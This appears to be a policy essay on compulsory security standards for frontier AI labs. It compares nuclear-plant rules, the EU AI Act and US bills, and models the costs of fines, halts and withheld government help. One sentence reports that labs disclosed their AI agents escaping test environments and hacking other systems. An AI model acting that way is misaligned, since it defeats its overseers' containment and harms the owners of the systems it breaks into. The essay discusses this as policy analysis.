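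Secure facilities are the most valuable benefit a government might reserve for labs that cooperate, but whether it can do so depends on whether the lab would build them with its own money. Suppose a hardened data centre would provide the whole 20-point cut in the chance of theft, which is worth $4bn to the lab and $20bn to the state. If the centre costs $3bn, the lab will build it without a subsidy, so the government can refuse to pay without putting the weights at risk. The lab would also rather join for $1bn than spend $3bn. If the centre costs $5bn, the lab will not build it alone, and a refusal leaves the state with an expected loss of $20bn.

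A lab that would have paid for the $3bn centre itself therefore has a reason to claim that it wouldn't. It could delay construction and wait for the government to subsidise it. The claim would no longer put pressure on the government if the law required every frontier lab to have such a facility, because the government could then reserve the subsidy for members without leaving any lab's weights exposed.

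## Compulsory minimum security for AI developers

A government can legally require every frontier lab to meet a minimum security standard, including labs that refuse to cooperate. A lab could then not use its weak security to extract help, and officials would not have to threaten to leave it exposed. American nuclear plants have operated under this kind of rule for decades, and the EU already has one for AI. The main doubt is whether a government would enforce the standard against a leading lab, since stopping the lab's work would also hurt the state.

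### How nuclear plants and the state divide the work

The companies that run American nuclear plants employ their own armed guards, and a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tells them what kind of attack to prepare for, known as the design basis threat. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the version that followed the September 11 attacks, describes attackers who are willing to die and may have help from an employee. They can strike in one group or several, by land or water, with vehicle bombs or through the plant's computers. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret.

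The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its security requirement at the largest attack that private guards can "reasonably be expected to defend" against. Guards cannot legally use the most powerful weapons, so larger attacks are mostly the government's job. A 1967 rule, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts operators from protecting a plant against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. It dates from a time when people feared Cuba might attack plants in Florida. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the NRC also left active defence against aircraft to the military and other federal bodies. For new reactors, the NRC's *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009) requires a design that limits the damage from a crash, for example by keeping the core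 cooled.

The operator therefore pays for the minimum security, and the state deals with threats beyond what that minimum covers. The state's responsibility does not depend on how cooperative the operator has been, and nobody would believe a threat to let Cuba bomb an uncooperative operator's plant.

Several commenters on the 2007 rule wanted a clear line where the operator's duty ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that fixed boundaries were "neither possible nor desirable". It expects guards to resist any attackers, however strong, and the authorities to send whatever is needed. It also defines the threat by what attackers can do, regardless of who sent them. This definition would suit AI labs, because a company that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell at first whether the intruder works for a gang or a government.

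The 1967 rule would suit AI labs much less than nuclear plants. If labs had no duty to defend themselves against foreign governments, the minimum standard would not cover the thieves that officials worry about most. The air force can also protect a nuclear plant without the operator's agreement, but the NSA cannot see inside a lab's network unless the lab or the law gives it access.

If the minimum standard did cover foreign hackers, the government would have to share some of what it knows about them. Nuclear operators need the secret details of the design basis threat to plan their defences, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares them with people who have clearances and a need to know. An uncooperative lab with a legal duty to stop certain state hacking groups would need similar briefings, because officials could hardly punish it for failing to stop methods they had refused to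 describe.

The security floor for nuclear plants may soon be lower. President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens, and in June 2026 the NRC proposed looser security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on the local police, though it welcomes tighter protection for some fuels that terrorists could use in a weapon. Like reactor owners, an AI lab that disliked a security floor could comply for now and lobby for a weaker rule.

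### What security rules have achieved in other industries

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how such rules work in practice by comparing seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. They found no single best design and lacked the data to say which regimes had produced the best security. They also interviewed 17 experts, but few worked at AI labs.

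Experience in defense and health care shows that companies' own assurances about their security are not enough. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now have to pass an outside assessment under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) before they can win contracts. Health regulators also found unexpected problems when they began to audit hospitals and insurers that had been assessing themselves.

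Regulators also need enough staff and a law that lasts. The number of investigators enforcing the health rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and in 2023 Congress let the law behind the programme expire. A regulator for frontier labs would have only a handful of companies to watch, but its guidance would go out of date much faster.

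Mitch and colleagues sketched a compulsory security regime for AI, which Congress would establish by law and an institute in the Commerce Department would enforce. Labs that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would face the strictest requirements, which aim at roughly SL3 and SL4 on RAND's security scale. These labs would have to report serious breaches within 72 hours and let government teams, perhaps from the NSA or CISA, stage mock attacks on their systems. Of the four approaches they consider, Mitch and colleagues expect this one to give the most security and burden the industry most. They leave policymakers to choose an approach based on how dangerous they think AI could become.

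Under this plan, inspections would include mock attacks by government experts, which are among the most useful kinds of security help. Even a lab that refused to cooperate would get this help, along with the briefings it needed to comply. A well-run minimum standard would therefore leave the government with less help to withhold.

### The duty in Europe

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. It requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate".

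The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's signatories must guard against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release throughout a model's life, and must consider insiders and physical security as well as hackers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that how much a company has to do depends on a "Security Goal" that the company specifies. The code therefore leaves companies much of the choice of which attackers to defend against.

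Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Executive Summary*, an online overview of the code. Article 55 still applies to Meta, as a compulsory minimum should, because it covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not the company signed.

Signing does bring a small advantage, though it was evidently not enough to persuade Meta. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the law, while other companies have to show it in some other way. The Commission can deny holdouts this convenience without making anyone's models easier to steal, so it is a rare exclusive benefit that the government loses nothing by withholding.

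The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, examine models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Next Web reported in August that it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Those investigations would concern hacking by the labs' models, so they may reveal little about how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty to protect weights from theft.

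### American laws and bills

The United States has no general minimum security requirement for AI labs, and the order behind the White House's voluntary framework rules out compulsory licences. The closest equivalent is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence law that took effect in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to set security rules for companies that develop, run, store or host AI for it. The rules cover model weights and must prioritise the most capable systems, which are likely to interest hackers most. The highest level of protection should be similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

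The Pentagon has to build these requirements into existing schemes such as CMMC. The law set a date for a progress report to Congress, 16 June 2026, but none for the requirements themselves. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that CMMC began with a defence law for 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. A similar delay would mean that the rules arrived in the early 2030s.

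Section 1513 also misses the labs most likely to hold out. It applies through contracts, so it doesn't bind labs that turn down military work or that the Pentagon has expelled. By designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon was giving up its means of requiring the company to guard its weights.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would bind labs directly. It covers developers that have trained a model above a certain size. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety plan. The plan would have to explain how the lab secures unpublished weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, and outside auditors would check each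 year whether the lab was following its plan.

The bill does not specify which attackers a lab must be able to stop, so the official could set the minimum almost anywhere between SL1 and SL5. A start-up that trained a frontier model for less than $1 billion would also not have to secure its weights, even though a rival needs to steal from only one lab to get a frontier model.

Two other measures address theft by foreign states but require nothing of labs. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a proposal by Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly for the NSA to write a security playbook. The playbook would include advice on protecting model weights and have a public version for companies. Congress had already directed the NSA, in section 6601 of the same defence law, to prepare guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign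 states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with penalties since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | None named in the article; the code mentions thieves and insiders |
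| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025, with no deadline for the requirements | The Pentagon's AI contractors | Hackers drawn to the most capable systems |
| Section 6601 | Law since December 2025 | The NSA | Foreign states |
| Young and Kelly's bill | Introduced in the Senate, with a companion in the House | The NSA | Foreign thieves, spies and saboteurs |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Large frontier developers | None named |

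The measures that mention foreign states only direct the NSA to give advice, and the two that cover labs in general don't specify an attacker. Section 1513 comes closest to a strict minimum security requirement against serious hackers, but a lab can avoid it by not working for the Pentagon.

### What a floor does to the threat

Suppose a compulsory minimum in the worked example cuts the risk of theft without government help from 30% to 13%, and government help can still cut it to 10%. Withholding help now adds only 3 percentage points to the risk, which costs the state $3bn on average. The state gains $5.2bn by refusing, so its threat to refuse becomes credible.

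But the same 3 points are worth only $0.6bn to the lab, and joining the agreement costs it $1bn, so it stays out. The floor has made the threat believable by making the help less important. Officials could get the lab to join by offering, on top of the remaining help, contracts or faster clearances worth a little over $0.4bn.

This result depends on the compulsory minimum and the help providing much the same protection. They may instead reinforce each other, as classified warnings and trained staff do. If help removes two-thirds of the remaining risk, as when it cuts a 30% risk to 10%, it would cut a 13% risk to about 4.3%.

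| | Help does much the same job as the floor | Help removes two-thirds of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft with the floor alone | 13% | 13% |
| Chance of theft with the floor and help | 10% | 4.3% |
| State's expected loss if it refuses help | $3bn | $8.7bn |
| Lab's expected loss without help | $0.6bn | $1.7bn |
| Result | Credible, but the lab stays out | Not credible |

In the right-hand column, the lab would join if it thought the chance of refusal was above 58%, but the government would still rather help than refuse. So a compulsory minimum does not reliably make security help a good bargaining tool.

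A compulsory minimum greatly reduces the expected loss if the threat to refuse security help fails. An uncooperative lab that meets the minimum and gets no help exposes the state to an expected loss of $13bn instead of $30bn. The government can then use contracts, fines or access to chips, instead of security help, to bargain over testing or limits on research.

### Whether the government would enforce it

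A lab might ignore the minimum and dare the government to enforce it. Suppose the required security costs the lab $5bn, including the delay to its work, and cuts its risk of theft from 30% to 13%, which is worth $3.4bn to the lab. The lab would then be $1.6bn better off breaking the law if it went unpunished. A lab that expected the government to protect it anyway would gain even more by breaking the law, because the required security would reduce its risk by less.

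The obvious penalty is a fine, which costs the state almost nothing to impose but is hard to make large enough. For a lab with $50bn in annual revenue, the EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of $1.5bn. Mitch and colleagues suggest penalties for the worst violations that start at $10m and might grow by $5m a day, capped at perhaps 2% of revenue, or $1bn for this lab. Both limits are below the $1.6bn the lab saves. If the regulator caught only half of all violators, the fine would have to exceed $3.2bn.

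The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. One violation that lasted a year would cost a lab at most $365 million, so a regulator would need to find several at once to make a rich lab comply. Congress could fix this by raising the maximum fine, which is easier than making a threat to refuse security help believable.

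Personal liability puts pressure on the people who make the decision. Executives who would let the company pay fines may be less willing to risk prison. Criminal penalties already exist for wilful misuse of health records and classified information, and the FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully defy an emergency order. Such penalties have little downside for the state unless key people resign or move abroad. But a prosecutor has to prove intent, which is hard when the duty is only to provide "adequate" security.

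The government can also take away contracts, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. This is a poor way to enforce minimum security requirements set by the contract, because ending the contract also ends the lab's duty to meet them. It works better alongside a general law, because the lab must still meet the requirements after losing the contract.

The strongest penalty is to stop the lab's work, but threatening this has the same credibility problem as threatening to refuse help. On the earlier assumption that a month's lead over foreign rivals is worth $5bn to the state, a 90-day halt at the leading lab could cost $15bn. The government could instead help the lab for $0.2bn and cut its risk of theft to 10%. Making the lab meet the minimum standard as well would save the state at most another $5.7bn. Even if a reputation for firmness were worth a further $5bn to the government, a 90-day halt would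 cost more than it gained, though a halt of a few weeks might be worthwhile.

That calculation assumes that no other American lab can take over the lead. If a competitor is only a month behind, stopping the leader for 90 days loses the country about one month's lead, worth $5bn. This case seems more realistic, since Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading companies were within a few months of each other. Close competition therefore makes it dangerous to refuse protection to any one lab, because a thief can choose the weakest, but it reduces the loss from halting one, because the others carry on.

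In the United States, a nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, and the NRC can suspend or revoke it. AI labs need no such licence. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for up to 90 days at a time after a full finding, but only to deal with an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a serious danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. Weak defences at a lab might not meet this test, since the main harm from the theft of a model could be a lost military lead or attacks by the thief years later.

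A halt also does not protect the weights a lab already has. Officials would have to order the lab to secure those too, and the lab might need months to install better equipment. Halting work therefore suits faults that a lab can fix quickly, such as giving too many employees access to the weights.

| Penalty | Cost to the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Very low | May be smaller than the cost of complying |
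| Personal liability | Low, unless key staff leave | Hard to prove intent under a vague rule |
| Loss of contracts | Depends on how much the state needs the models | Labs can live without them, or may expect exceptions |
| Halt of a few weeks | Moderate | Fixes only simple faults |
| Long shutdown | High, unless another domestic lab is close behind | Officials would want to end it early |

Governments sometimes accept a short loss of access to AI models. The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for 18 days, and the NSA lost access too. But the Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have kept them in place for several months.

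In the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, regulators used penalties sparingly. They usually gave a company a plan and a deadline for fixing its faults, and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. The threat of punishment may work so well that regulators seldom need to punish, or regulators may be too lenient; the study does not show which. Either way, a regulator with a range of penalties can start with one it is clearly willing to use, such as a fine.

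### What it would cost the labs

The main drawback of strong security is that it slows work. Brundage argues that a company could not accept a measure that halved its research speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. If fewer people have access to the weights, fewer can contribute to some projects, and mistakes may take longer to find if teams cannot discuss each other's methods. Brundage also thinks labs cannot require security clearances for everyone, because too many of their important researchers are not US citizens.

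A floor removes part of this problem because American competitors would have to follow the same rules, though foreign ones would not. If the floor slowed all the American labs by one month, the state would lose about $5bn on the assumption above, well below the $17bn that the floor saves when a lab would otherwise have had no protection. But if the government would have helped the lab anyway, the floor saves at most $5.7bn, and a five-week delay would cancel the gain. A strict floor is therefore easier to justify if it concentrates on measures that do not slow research much.

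American courts do not let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate for reactors, though it can consider cost when choosing among ways to provide that protection. By contrast, Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh better security for AI against the harm of slowing its development. This makes it easier for a lab to argue that a security measure would help China by slowing the lab down, and officials will find that claim hard to check.

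Guarding the weights seems to be the cheapest first step. Brundage points out that almost nobody at a lab needs to handle them directly, even to do research. Employees can send questions to a model, much as customers do now, while the weights stay in a locked-down data centre. He would install equipment at both ends of every cable to check that only expected kinds of traffic pass through, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. He thinks protecting most research ideas as well would cost too much.

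Some of the technology is still missing. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips work on it, could not yet handle the largest models when Brundage wrote in 2025. He suggests that governments pay for research and share the results with every company. This would help holdouts as well as members, but it would also make the minimum security cheaper to meet, so labs would have less reason to resist it.

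### Attackers the floor would not stop

RAND's proposed regime goes no higher than SL4, so it would not stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Stopping such an operation requires SL5, which will not be attainable before 2028 or 2029 even if the draft standard's plans succeed. A law requiring SL5 today would force labs to break the law or stop work, and officials would have to grant exemptions at once. Mitch and colleagues suggest SL5 for AI systems that analyse top-secret data, but a company can turn down that work.

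The remaining gap may be small for an ordinary frontier model, but the most valuable unreleased model in the country is likely to be the target of a top-priority operation. Suppose such an operation would succeed 40% of the time against a lab that met the legal minimum, and 10% of the time if the NSA and the FBI did everything they could to help. Withholding their help would cost the state $30bn, more than in the original example, even though the lab had obeyed the law.

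A regulator could raise the minimum standard as security technology improves. The NRC has kept this option for nuclear plants, saying it may expect more of private guards if better means of defence become available to them. But until a company can build SL5, the labs most attractive to thieves will still depend on the state for the hardest part of their defence.
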